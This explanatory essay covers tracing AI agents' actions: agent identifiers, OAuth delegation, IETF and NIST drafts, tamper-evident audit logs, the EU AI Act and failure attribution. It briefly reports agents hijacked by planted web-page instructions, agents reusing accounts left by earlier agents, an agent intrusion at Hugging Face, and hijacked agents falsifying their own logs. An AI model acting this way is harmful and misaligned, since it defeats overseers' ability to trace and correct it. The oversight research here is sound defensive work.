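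The hardest case is a successor that starts with an empty context and its predecessor's notes. When a deployer reloads a saved conversation in full, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the ID, because earlier incidents may help explain what the agent does next. This successor has only the notes, so a new ID linked to the old one seems better. If it kept the old ID, an investigator might assume that it knew everything its predecessor had read, such as the customer's admission that they never posted the parcel. If the new ID had no link, a deployer could get rid of an agent's bad record by having the agent write notes for a replacement.

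This boundary is partly a convention. When Codex replaces a long context with a shorter one in the middle of a run, the result isn't very different from a new agent starting with its predecessor's notes. But assigning a new ID at each replacement would split one task across many IDs, so keeping the same ID is more practical.

Deployers also can't record connections they don't see. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new chat, the deployer could detect this only by comparing its users' inputs, which is invasive. In the July incident at AISI, later agents used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left for others to find. A deployer that records links only when one agent starts another would have missed that connection.

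### Blame, shutdown and statistics

Giving each instance its own ID helps an investigator establish who did what. To assign blame for the refund on order A173, the investigator needs to identify the instance that issued it, and then the people and companies behind that instance.

Someone who wants to shut down a faulty agent needs to find everything that shares the fault. If an attacker has hijacked one chat, the retailer should stop that chat and any sub-agents it started, and leave other chats running. If last night's model update is the problem, the retailer should stop every instance of the new version. With only a system identifier, the retailer would have to close its whole support service to stop one hijacked chat. With only instance identifiers, it would have to work out which of thousands of chats used the new version.

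Shutdown is also when an ID that works across services is most useful. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions while using many websites, flooding some with messages and sending others malformed requests. Each website can revoke the agent's key or block its internet address, but the agent can keep using the others. If the websites all receive the same ID, they can report that ID to the deployer, which can shut the agent down.

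An individual instance is usually too small a unit for statistics. A retailer that wants to compare two versions of its agent needs to group runs by version, so it needs the system identifier on every run, including those that nobody complained about. It can't calculate a failure rate from a database of incidents alone, because the database contains only the failures, and fifty incidents would be much more alarming in 500 runs than in 500,000.

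Fine-grained records can serve all three purposes, because an analyst can combine them later but can't split a coarse record into its parts. This is a good reason to give every instance an identifier and group instances by version, user or ancestor when necessary. However, the records then contain more information about individual users.

### What a clean history is worth

An identifier is only a name and gives no indication of what the agent will do. Incidents recorded under it can be informative, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

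Suppose a long-lived instance has handled 20 refunds without a recorded incident. If its runs were independent and somebody would have noticed every failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would still be about 14%. An instance that handles a single complaint has no history. The retailer could pool 3,000 clean runs of the same version to bring the limit down to about 0.1%, but the lower limit would apply only to that version under similar conditions. The next version may behave quite differently, as some of the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested did.

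A bad history is more informative, at least about which failures are possible. One well-documented incident shows that the system can fail in that way, but not how often.

An ID can include a certificate, such as an auditor's statement that the agent deletes sensitive information after use, but the people who seek certificates may not be the most trustworthy. In 2025, Chan and colleagues cited the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A company that certifies agents could attract the same kind of customer if it doesn't check their claims properly.

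### On whose behalf the agent acts

An instance's ID doesn't show who gave the agent its authority. Chan and colleagues define "identity binding" as verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this with number plates, which connect a car to its registered keeper. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when someone has a legal reason to ask.

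Many agents access services through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The application receives a token, a string that lets it do certain things on the user's behalf. If an agent uses an employee's token, the service's records show only the employee. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at two in the morning because it followed instructions on a web page. In the records, this looks like an ordinary export by an employee.

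RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth published in January 2020, lets one token name two parties. The token's `sub` field names the person who delegated the authority, and its `act` field names whoever is using it. If the support agent's token named a customer-service manager in `sub` and the agent in `act`, the payment company's record of the refund could show both. This wouldn't settle who is to blame, because the manager may have authorised refunds in general without knowing about this one. Chan and colleagues also note that several people may share responsibility for an agent's actions.

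Delegation becomes harder to verify when authority passes through several agents. Suppose the manager lets the support agent refund up to £100, and the support agent asks a specialised refund agent to pay no more than £40. If the refund agent then requests a payment of £90, the payment company ought to be able to see that this exceeds the £40 limit. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft standard, states that each step should only be able to narrow the authority, and that existing tokens give an outside company no built-in way to check this across several steps. Often only the token issuer's policy enforces the limit, so the payment company has to trust that the issuer applied it.

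### Identity standards after November 2026

A retailer, a payment company and a courier need to agree on an identifier's format and how to check it before they can all recognise it. Much of the work on reaching such agreements takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco devoted several sessions to agents. None of the proposals for agents described here is a finished standard.

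*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), one of the more advanced proposals, mostly reuses existing technology. It treats an agent as a "workload", the industry's term for a piece of running software. Each agent must have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the workload's identity exists, and credentials that prove cryptographically that the identifier belongs to it. The credentials should expire quickly, and the language model must never have access to them, so that planted text can't make it reveal them. The proposal calls fixed API keys an "antipattern", partly because anyone who copies a key can use it.

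The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with one of its own, known as AIMS.

A workload may be much larger than what *IDs for AI Systems* calls an instance. If the retailer runs its support agent as a single service, one identifier could cover thousands of customers' chats. The payment company could use that identifier to check that a request came from the retailer's agent, but it wouldn't be enough for the investigator to find the run behind order A173 unless the retailer also added an identifier for each chat.

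The participants in San Francisco were aware of this problem. Flanagan (2026), a consultant on digital identity, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* on a joint session about the identifiers that OAuth gives to applications. Flanagan observes that people in the field have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it. The distinction mattered less when an application did the same thing for every user.

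*Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft by engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies, would let a service accept agents that are new to it. The platform that hosts an agent would vouch for it under an identifier that the platform never reuses for another agent. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf and leaves delegation from a user to other mechanisms. It is exploratory and has no formal standing at the IETF.

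Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. Competing proposals matter for tracing because an identifier is of little use to an investigator at a company whose systems can't read it.

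Traceability itself is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF to hold a session on auditing agents that act across several services. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session under the same name took place in November. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to set up a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the work's scope. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), describes an audit trail that would run from what the user wanted, through each delegation, to what the agents did.

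The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on identity for agents. In February, a draft paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It invited comments until 2 April on questions such as how a company might identify its agents and what information about them is essential. In October, Booth and others published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on NIST's cybersecurity blog.

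### Agents without an ID

Some agents will never carry an ID, which is an objection to the scheme. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a capable model and run an agent privately, with no deployer to assign an ID. People who intend harm have a good reason to do this.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whose agent has acted even when it belongs to a large developer. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent whose origin was not yet publicly known. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

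Chan and colleagues reply that services can press people to use IDs. A bank could require an ID before an agent makes a large transfer, and other services could admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests they can make. People who run their own agents would then need an easy way to get an ID. The model for this is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated issuing security certificates to websites.

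This is a reasonable answer for hobbyists, and it would restrict what an anonymous agent can do through services that check. It wouldn't restrict an agent that breaks into a system, because an intruder bypasses the checks. Services would also struggle to apply the rule to agents alone. Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that a service that also deals with ordinary programs can't easily demand IDs from everything, since those programs have none. It could use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from software, but these are unreliable.

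### Stolen and borrowed IDs

If services favor agents that have IDs, those IDs become worth stealing. A thief could send spam or commit fraud under another agent's ID, and Chan and colleagues worry that innocent users would be blamed and would lack the money or expertise to show what had gone wrong. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk.

People could willingly lend their IDs to others. Someone could also use a trusted agent to buy a product for a person the seller would have refused, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. Lenders would at least risk damaging their own reputations, but Chan and colleagues think the transfer of goods would be difficult to track or prevent.

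They conclude that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation. For order A173, the investigator should check whether the retailer's own log contains the refund call that the payment company attributes to the agent. If it doesn't, someone else may have used the ID, or the log may be incomplete.

### What an ID reveals about its user

An identifier that works across services helps to trace a malfunctioning agent, and for the same reason it helps to track the person using the agent. In Flanagan's comparison, a company might learn that a traveller visited several airlines' websites, or it might learn that they asked an agent for a cheap flight that would suit their medical condition and get them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Agents' requests can reveal what people want and under what constraints, and services that receive the same identifier could combine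 what they know.

Several measures would limit the exposure. Services could receive only the attributes they need, and an agent can prove its authority to act without revealing who granted it. A deployer could also use a different identifier at each service and keep a private list linking them. This would stop the services from combining their records directly, but they would need the deployer's help to notice that the same agent was causing trouble at all of them. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could steal records like this list and governments could force deployers to hand them over.

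How much this matters depends on the agent. The support agent acts for a retailer, and the payment company already knows who is getting the refund. A personal assistant might act for one person at dozens of services over several years, and a single identifier would link all of that activity into a record of that person's daily life.

### Reasons to adopt IDs, and reasons not to

A deployer gains little from being the first to adopt IDs, because an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues point out that tools for supervising an agent or undoing its actions, by contrast, are useful even if nobody else has them.

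Identifying an agent could also put its user at a disadvantage. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement challenges some business models. A shop that can recognise such agents might slow them down or turn them away, so their users would be better off not identifying them.

Chan and colleagues think outside pressure could overcome this. Governments could require IDs for certain transactions, services could give better access to agents that have one, and large companies could avoid dealing with agents that don't. The EU's AI Act already requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, and later versions of this notice could include an identifier. They cite HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, as a precedent. It became the norm without a central authority enforcing it, after advocates campaigned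 for it and browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked it.

A few browser makers could put a warning in front of almost everyone who used the web, but it is less clear who could do the same for agents. Payments are a more promising place to start, because financial companies already have to check identities for some transactions. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments where an agent can have a large effect on the world, such as in financial transactions or contact with real people, rather than IDs for every agent. A payment company could, for instance, require an ID for automated refunds above a certain amount, which would give the retailer a reason to issue one for each chat.

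## What a log must record, and what makes it trustworthy

An identifier can lead the investigator to the run that refunded order A173, but that is little help if the retailer's log of the run looks like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Called `lookup_order` |
| 10:02:15 | Called `issue_refund` |
| 10:02:19 | Sent message to customer |

The log doesn't show how much the agent refunded, which order the refund was for, or whether anyone approved it. An employee could also have edited the log after it was written.

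### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set one condition for each of the five parts of their verdict, and argue that an audit fails if any condition is missing.

Action recoverability means that the log contains every action that matters to the retailer's policies, in enough detail to reconstruct it. These actions include tool calls, approvals and handovers to other agents, but not everything that happens inside the model. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately, because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an auditor needs five fields for each action: the time, the tool, its input, its result and the instance's identifier. If the three lines above record the agent's only actions, the log covers 100% of them but holds only two of the five fields, so its "record fidelity" is 40%.

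Lifecycle coverage concerns the stages around those actions, such as retries and approvals. Perhaps the agent misread the price and first tried to refund £400, the payment tool rejected the call, and a human then told the agent to refund £40. The run would have five stages, of which the log shows three. An auditor who saw only those three would take this for a routine refund. Nian and colleagues also add up how many steps, or how much time, the missing stages contained, since a missing stage could be one step or a thousand. They leave open how to tell whether a log has no approval stage because nobody approved the action or because nobody recorded the approval. Markers at the start and end of each stage might distinguish the two cases.

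Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the log whether an action complied with a rule.

Attributing responsibility for an action requires a log that identifies the whole chain, from the component that carried out the action back to the person or company that started it. If the support agent passed order A173 to a specialised refund agent, a log that names only the refund agent leaves out the support agent and the person or company that started the chain.

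People made some of the relevant decisions long before the run, such as choosing the model version and allowing the agent to pay out up to £100 on its own. Ojewale and colleagues would record such approvals, and any exceptions to the normal procedure, as separate events with the reasons. Their audit trail covers a model's training, release and monitoring. Nian and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover individual tool calls or retries, so the investigator could need a record of those as well.

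The fifth condition, evidence integrity, is protection against later changes. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | The storage system only accepts additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | A chain of hashes links the entries, so a change to one conflicts with those after it |
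| 3 | Digital signatures let an outsider check the entries without relying on the original system |

The framework has a threshold for each condition but no guidance on where to set it, so a deployer has to decide how much coverage and detail is enough.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

To check the retailer's rule that a human must approve every refund above £100 before the agent pays it, a program needs the refund amount, the approval, and the times of the approval and the payment. The program can answer that the refund complied, that it broke the rule, or ⊥, which means the program cannot tell from the log.

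Nian and colleagues state a condition under which the answer must be ⊥. Let *F* be the set of fields that the rule needs, and let *S* be the steps in the run that could supply them, including any approval step. If the log is missing a field in *F* for every step in *S*, the rule is undecidable. This follows because the rule is decidable only if the fields recovered from all the steps in *S* together include everything in *F*, and a field missing from every step is also missing from the combined set.

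Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it has large practical consequences. If a log never records approvals, a program can't decide whether a £140 refund followed the £100 rule. Nor can it decide any other rule that depends on approval, such as rules on gift cards or changes of address. If 3 of the retailer's 10 rules mention approval, the program can decide at most 70% of the rules.

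The required fields should depend on the case. Anyone who can see that the refund for order A173 was £40 knows that it needed no approval under the £100 rule. Read literally, however, the proposition also makes the rule undecidable for this order, because approval is one of the fields the rule needs.

If the log has an approval field and the software writes "none" in it, the log shows that a £140 refund broke the rule requiring approval. Without that field, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the refund was approved, and adding the field today won't show whether last month's refunds were. The investigator may still find a manager's email approving one of them, but nobody can check 100,000 refunds that way.

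The proposition covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues leave to future research rules that depend on what a message means, such as a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. A common choice, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

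*h*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

A toy hash function can be computed by hand. It adds the number in the entry to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is set to 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order A173 | 37 × (0 + 173) = 6,401 | 401 |
| 2. Refund £40 | 37 × (401 + 40) = 16,317 | 317 |
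| 3. Receive payment confirmation 586 | 37 × (317 + 586) = 33,411 | 411 |

Suppose an employee changes the second entry to £90. An auditor who recalculates its hash gets 37 × (401 + 90) = 18,167, which ends in 167, but the log contains 317. If the employee had also replaced 317 with 167, the third entry's hash wouldn't match, because 37 × (167 + 586) = 27,861 ends in 861 and the log contains 411. To hide a change to an old entry, the employee would therefore have to change every hash after it. Deleting the second entry, or swapping it with the third, would also cause a mismatch.

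(The toy function is far too weak for real use. A refund of £1,040 would also give 317, so a forger could make that change without touching a single hash.)

The chain does not reveal every false or missing entry. If the retailer's software records £40 when the agent refunded £90, every hash still matches. If the agent pays the customer twice and the software records only one payment, the chain has no gap. Someone can also cut off the end of the log. If they remove the third entry, the first two still have the correct hashes, 401 and 317.

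The keeper of the log can also rewrite the whole chain. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so the retailer could change the refund to £90 and replace the hashes with 401, 167 and 861. An auditor who saw only the new version would find nothing wrong with it.

*Agent Audit Trail*, a draft standard by Sharif (2026), differs slightly in that each entry stores the SHA-256 hash of the complete entry before it. The newest entry is unprotected until another follows, unless someone signs it.

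### Signatures and outside copies

To sign an entry, the signer combines it with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the result with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. If an independent company signs the retailer's entries, the retailer can't change the refund to £90, because it can't sign the new version. If the retailer holds the key itself, it can sign a false chain.

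Log entries also have to be signed early. Nian and colleagues note that signing an existing log guarantees only that nobody has changed it since. If the entry for order A173 spent a month in an editable database, a signature added today can't show whether anyone changed it during that month. Signatures also don't reveal whether someone has deleted the last entries in a log, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid.

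The retailer can guard against both cutting and rewriting by giving the latest hash to an outside organisation. If that organisation holds 411, the retailer can't later present a chain that ends in 861, or one that stops at 317. The organisation doesn't need to see the complaint or the refund. But the protection begins only when the hash is sent, so a company that sends its latest hash every midnight can still rewrite that afternoon's entries until then.

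Under the August revision of Sharif's draft, an outside authority can certify when an entry existed, and each session should end with a closing entry that gives the number of entries and a hash covering the whole session. The closing entry lets an auditor tell if someone has removed the last few entries. If someone removes the closing entry too, the log looks as if the agent had crashed, so the closing hash is most useful when a copy is kept elsewhere.

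A transparency log is a more elaborate kind of outside copy. It is a register that only accepts additions, issues a receipt for each signed record, and must show every reader the same history. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the IETF draft with the short title *Agent Auditing Architecture*, pairs the log with attestation, which is evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when it made a record. For deployments where a dishonest register is a concern, the draft suggests using several registers and comparing them.

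None of this corrects false entries or fills in missing ones. To find them, the investigator needs someone else's record of the same event.

### Who keeps the log

The support agent, the retailer and the payment company could each keep a record of order A173.

| Who keeps the log | What it can contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its context, outputs and tool results | A faulty or hijacked agent can leave things out or write false entries |
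| The deployer (the retailer) | Every input and output of the agent, plus approvals and settings | The retailer may be to blame, and it controls the log |
| The service provider (the payment company) | Each request that arrived, and what the company did about it | It lacks the complaint, the policy text and the agent's other actions |

Kühlewind and Birkholz say that an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't, on their own, prove to a third party what happened if someone denies it. Their draft therefore separates the record store from the agent. Sharif's August revision allows agents to record themselves in low-trust settings, as long as the log is labeled as self-recorded. In higher-trust settings, a separate component should write the log, such as a gateway that every tool call passes through. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft on the IETF's site, has the log's operator sign each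 entry so that the agent can't forge the record of its actions.

A recorder can be independent of the agent without being independent of the deployer. Sharif's claim that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records" may be true of the gateway software, but the retailer that runs it could have a strong incentive to do so. A gateway protects the log of order A173 against a hijacked agent, but offers much less protection against a retailer that wants to hide an improper refund.

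For this reason, the payment company's record is valuable even though it contains so little. Suppose the retailer's log shows one refund of £40 and the payment company's shows two. The investigator now knows where to look, though not which log is right, since the payment company may have processed one call twice. Chan and colleagues think the deployer's log is better for studying how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the provider's is better for studying the effects of the tool itself. Providers also benefit from keeping logs, which can help them prevent abuse.

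To compare logs, an investigator has to match their entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every request carry a trace identifier, which stays the same throughout a task, and a reference to the event that led to it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's. If each party recorded what it received and passed on under the same trace identifier, the user could find out where the request for a cheap fare got lost and whom to ask for a refund.

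The draft acknowledges that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

The timing of an entry matters too. If the software records an approval only after paying the customer, the entry is poor evidence that anyone approved the payment beforehand. Sharif's August revision therefore requires two entries for each payment by a high-risk system, one before the agent acts and one with the result. This also helps if the software crashes in between, because the investigator will see a first entry with no result and know to ask the payment company whether the money moved.

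### What recording costs in time

Nian and colleagues report how long it takes to check and record each tool call, as measured in Aegis, a tool that some of them helped build. Aegis intercepts each call before it runs, scans it for signs of danger, compares it with the deployer's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes signed records in a hash chain.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. It was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 for 99%. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to produce an output, so the median delay adds less than 1% to that time. A run with 200 tool calls would take about 1.7 seconds longer.

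In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a retailer whose agent makes 100,000 legitimate refund calls a year would have about 1,200 of them blocked or delayed. A call held for a human to release would wait far longer than 8.3 milliseconds.

The measurement is good evidence that logging would not noticeably slow an agent down. But it comes from the tool's developers, and they tested calls one after another, whereas a busy retailer would have many at once. The records were also less reliable in capturing the chain of agents behind each call than the component that made it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside their group has replicated the results and that they have not yet fully audited a working system.

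### Why the agent's explanation is not a record of the cause

If the investigator asked the agent why it refunded order A173, the model would generate a new output from a context that now includes the refund. The answer would probably be clear and confident, but it would not be a readout of the calculation that produced the refund call.

In the toy case of the support agent's first step, a random draw of 0.50 makes the agent look up the order, and a draw of 0.70 makes it escalate. If an investigator asked why it escalated, the agent might say that the dispute needed human judgement. If it had looked up the order instead, it could have said just as fluently that it needed the order details first. Neither answer would mention the draw, because the draw isn't in the text that the model reads. The agent might also give a different reason if the investigator asked again.

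An explanation can still be correct, and it can suggest what to test. If the agent says it refunded the customer because of the note asking staff to be generous, the investigator can test this by re-running the agent with and without the note. The log should record the explanation as the agent's statement, separate from the evidence of what the agent did. Sharif's format blurs this distinction somewhat, because its decision entries have optional fields for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. If the model supplies these numbers, they are part of the agent's own account, even though they look like measurements.

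The reasoning that some models write out before they act is also an incomplete record, because it can omit factors that influenced the action.

Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that an agent's explanations of its actions are of very little use in a dispute, where the first questions are who authorised the transaction and within what limits. Neely prefers the approach in a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow. There, a limit enforced outside the model allowed an $18 refund and blocked a $40 one, and the record showed this. Neely also thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that only drafts summaries or books meetings, which seems right as long as the meetings are unimportant.

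### How long to keep logs

Some harms appear long after the run that caused them. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, decides whom to hire and later assesses how well they perform. If the agent is biased, each decision may look fine on its own. The bias might become visible only when someone compares many companies' hiring over several years, and by then the original agent may no longer exist.

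They conclude that logs may have to be kept long after the agents they describe no longer exist, and that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents when one agent continues another's work. They also suggest recording how long an agent has been running and what it reads from and writes to its memory.

The support agent could cause a smaller version of this problem. Suppose in January it records in a note that a customer makes dishonest claims. The retailer replaces the agent in May, and the new agent inherits the note. In September, the new agent denies the customer a refund because of it. If the retailer deletes logs after six months, the investigator can see that the new agent read the note but not why the old one wrote it. To find out, the investigator needs the January log and a record connecting the two agents, however long the retailer keeps the September log.

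The retailer can keep its logs to a manageable size by saving only the text that each step adds to the agent's context. Suppose the context grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 200 steps, and each token takes up about four bytes. Saving the whole context at every step would use about 80 megabytes, because the early text is saved up to 200 times. Saving only the additions would use 0.8 megabytes. If a shortened context replaces the original, the software would have to save that too, or nobody could reconstruct the model's input.

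### Privacy, and who may read the logs

A detailed log of the support agent also contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents will be nearly equivalent to information about their users. Agent activity may be easier to monitor than human activity, because it all passes through a few deployers. Governments or deployers could use this information for surveillance.

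Many business customers already ask for less logging. Chan and colleagues describe services that promise not to record inputs and outputs, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also limits what companies may store about people and gives people a right to have some of it erased.

One remedy is to match the level of detail to the risk. A deployer might keep only summaries or samples for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, and complete records for one that moves money. But the deployer has to choose the level before anything goes wrong, so if an agent unexpectedly does something serious in a low-risk setting, the details will be missing.

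Another is to restrict who can read the logs. Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A researcher might get only statistics about many runs, an auditor individual runs without names, and an investigator the full record of order A173. The number of records a reader can see can vary too. A regulator could have access to everything, only the results of approved searches, or only particular records after giving a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues recommend giving readers the minimum they legitimately need, and suggest that an independent party could approve requests to identify users. The US derivatives regulator works partly in this way, collecting identifying information only about traders above a certain size.

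Some designs keep the content out of the audit trail, because restricting access does not protect customers from the company that holds the logs or from anyone who steals them. Sharif's format stores hashes of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool details instead of the text. If the retailer keeps the text, it must store it in a separate system. The investigator can use the hashes to confirm that a text the retailer produces later is the original, but couldn't replay the run from the hashes alone, because they can't restore deleted text.

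Hashing also doesn't reliably hide short, predictable content, because someone can guess the content and check the guess against the hash. Sharif says that nobody can recover the content from its hash, but suppose order numbers are a letter A and three digits, and refunds are at most £100. There are then 1,000 possible orders and 10,000 possible amounts in pence. Someone who knows the format of a refund call could hash all 10 million combinations within seconds on an ordinary computer to find the match. Adding a secret random value to the details before hashing them would prevent this.

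Kühlewind and Birkholz would likewise put only a hash in the transparency log and keep the conversation elsewhere. They point out that registering a hash still reveals that an interaction took place and when. A shared trace identifier carries the same tracking risk as a shared agent identifier, so they suggest encrypting it so that only particular auditors can read it.

Deleting a customer's data also causes a problem for a hash chain, because it changes the entry and breaks the link to the next one. In Sharif's format, the retailer replaces the entry with a marker that keeps the original hash, and auditors accept the break. A dishonest retailer could use this to remove an awkward entry. The marker would show that something had been removed and the stated reason, but the auditor could not tell from it whether a customer had asked for the deletion.

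Nian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping complete records conflicts with protecting data, and say their work does not establish which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit.

### Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, AI systems classed as high-risk will have to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain, and it doesn't require hash chains or signatures.

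Article 19 of the original *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) requires a system's provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period.

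These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
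| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products. Sharif's August 2026 revision still uses the old date, so anyone who relies on it for legal deadlines would get them wrong.

An agent that handles refunds for an ordinary retailer probably isn't high-risk, so these three articles wouldn't require it to keep a log. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants probably is. But six months is a short time for the kind of hiring bias that Chan and colleagues describe. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to leave time for audits and investigations.

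### Draft standards for audit records

If the retailer and the payment company store their records in incompatible formats, comparing them takes much longer. Several documents on the IETF's website propose common formats, but none is an adopted standard. The drafts by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts, meaning their authors submitted them and no IETF group has taken them on. Sharif's draft lists its intended status as "Standards Track", which is only its author's goal. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months and carries a warning not to cite it except as work in progress.

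Sharif's draft, first posted in March 2026, is more concrete. It specifies the fields of each entry, including the time, the agent's identifier and version, the type of action and the outcome. It does not require a field for approval, though it has an optional field for cases where a human overrides the agent and a separate type of entry for cases the agent passes to a human. A retailer could therefore follow the format and still be unable to check its £100 rule, unless it also recorded who approved each refund.

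Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, last revised in September, outlines a whole system and includes example records with placeholder field names. It proposes four types of record, one each for conversations and approvals, actions, the handing of authority from one party to another, and changes to an agent's permissions. An investigator could use the permission records to work out how much the support agent was allowed to refund at 10:02 on the day in question, even if the retailer had since changed the limit. For conversations, the draft's main candidate is a format from *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a February draft.

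Kühlewind's request for an IETF session on auditing, which preceded the one in November, shows how much remains to be agreed. The proposed group would define a common model for audit records and a way to pass trace information between services, probably by extending HTTP and perhaps OAuth tokens. The aim is to establish who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. In August, *Decision Records* (2026), an individual draft that collects positions from the IETF's mailing lists, still described the working group as "proposed".

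## Finding which step and which agent caused an outcome

A complete and trustworthy log can still leave the cause of a refund open. Imagine that the retailer now splits its support work among three agents. Order A173 is a clearance item, which the refund policy excludes, but the customer gets £40 back anyway. The log shows every step:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | Opens the refund policy |
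| 2 | Planning agent | Misreads it and tells the refund agent that the order qualifies |
| 3 | Refund agent | Writes a call to refund £40, which the software holds for approval |
| 4 | Approval agent | Approves the call |
| 5 | Refund agent | Receives confirmation that the payment went through |

The refund agent executed the payment, but the run went wrong earlier, when the planning agent misread the policy. These two facts don't establish what caused the refund, because the customer would not have received it if the planning agent had read the policy correctly, or if the approval agent had refused the call.

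*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) calls blaming the payment call "a category error", because the call only carries out an earlier decision. The call is tempting to blame because it is the easiest step to find in the log.

### The Who&When benchmark

Researchers call the search for the responsible step and agent *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test of whether AI can do it. The test is built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems.

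The benchmark asks for the "decisive error". Let *τ* be the original trajectory, and let *τ*′ be the trajectory that would follow if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. Write *Z* = 1 for a failure and *Z* = 0 for a success. Agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. For order A173, both the misreading and the approval qualify, so the benchmark's answer would be the planning agent at step 2.

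Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. They divided the logs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked each other's work. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. The labels are therefore careful opinions about what would have happened, and the experts did not always agree at first.

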